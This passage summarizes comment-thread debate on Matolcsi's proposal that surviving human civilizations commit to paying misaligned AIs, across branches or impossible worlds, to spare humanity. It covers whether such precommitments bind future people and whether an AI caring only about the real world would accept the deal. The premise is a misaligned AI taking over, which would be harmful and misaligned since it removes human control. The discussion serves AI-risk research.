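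In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Dai doubted that such a commitment could bind anyone. He said a child might order their future self to spend all their money on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the order. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Dai replied that rich people today soon run out of good uses for extra money, but future people pursuing their deepest goals might not, so even that small share could matter to them. Matolcsi eventually promised only to remember how frightening the earlier period had been and to argue for the scheme if no serious new objection had appeared.

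One commenter on the post cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act consistently over time. Neither that person nor an AI with the same attitude would give anything up for the sake of an impossible world. But either could still accept the insurance in the first three rows of the table if they counted every branch as real, since every payment there comes from a civilization that exists. If alignment is hard, the scheme does not need a prior over impossible worlds as long as even one civilization in a thousand survives, but it depends completely on such a prior if practically none do.
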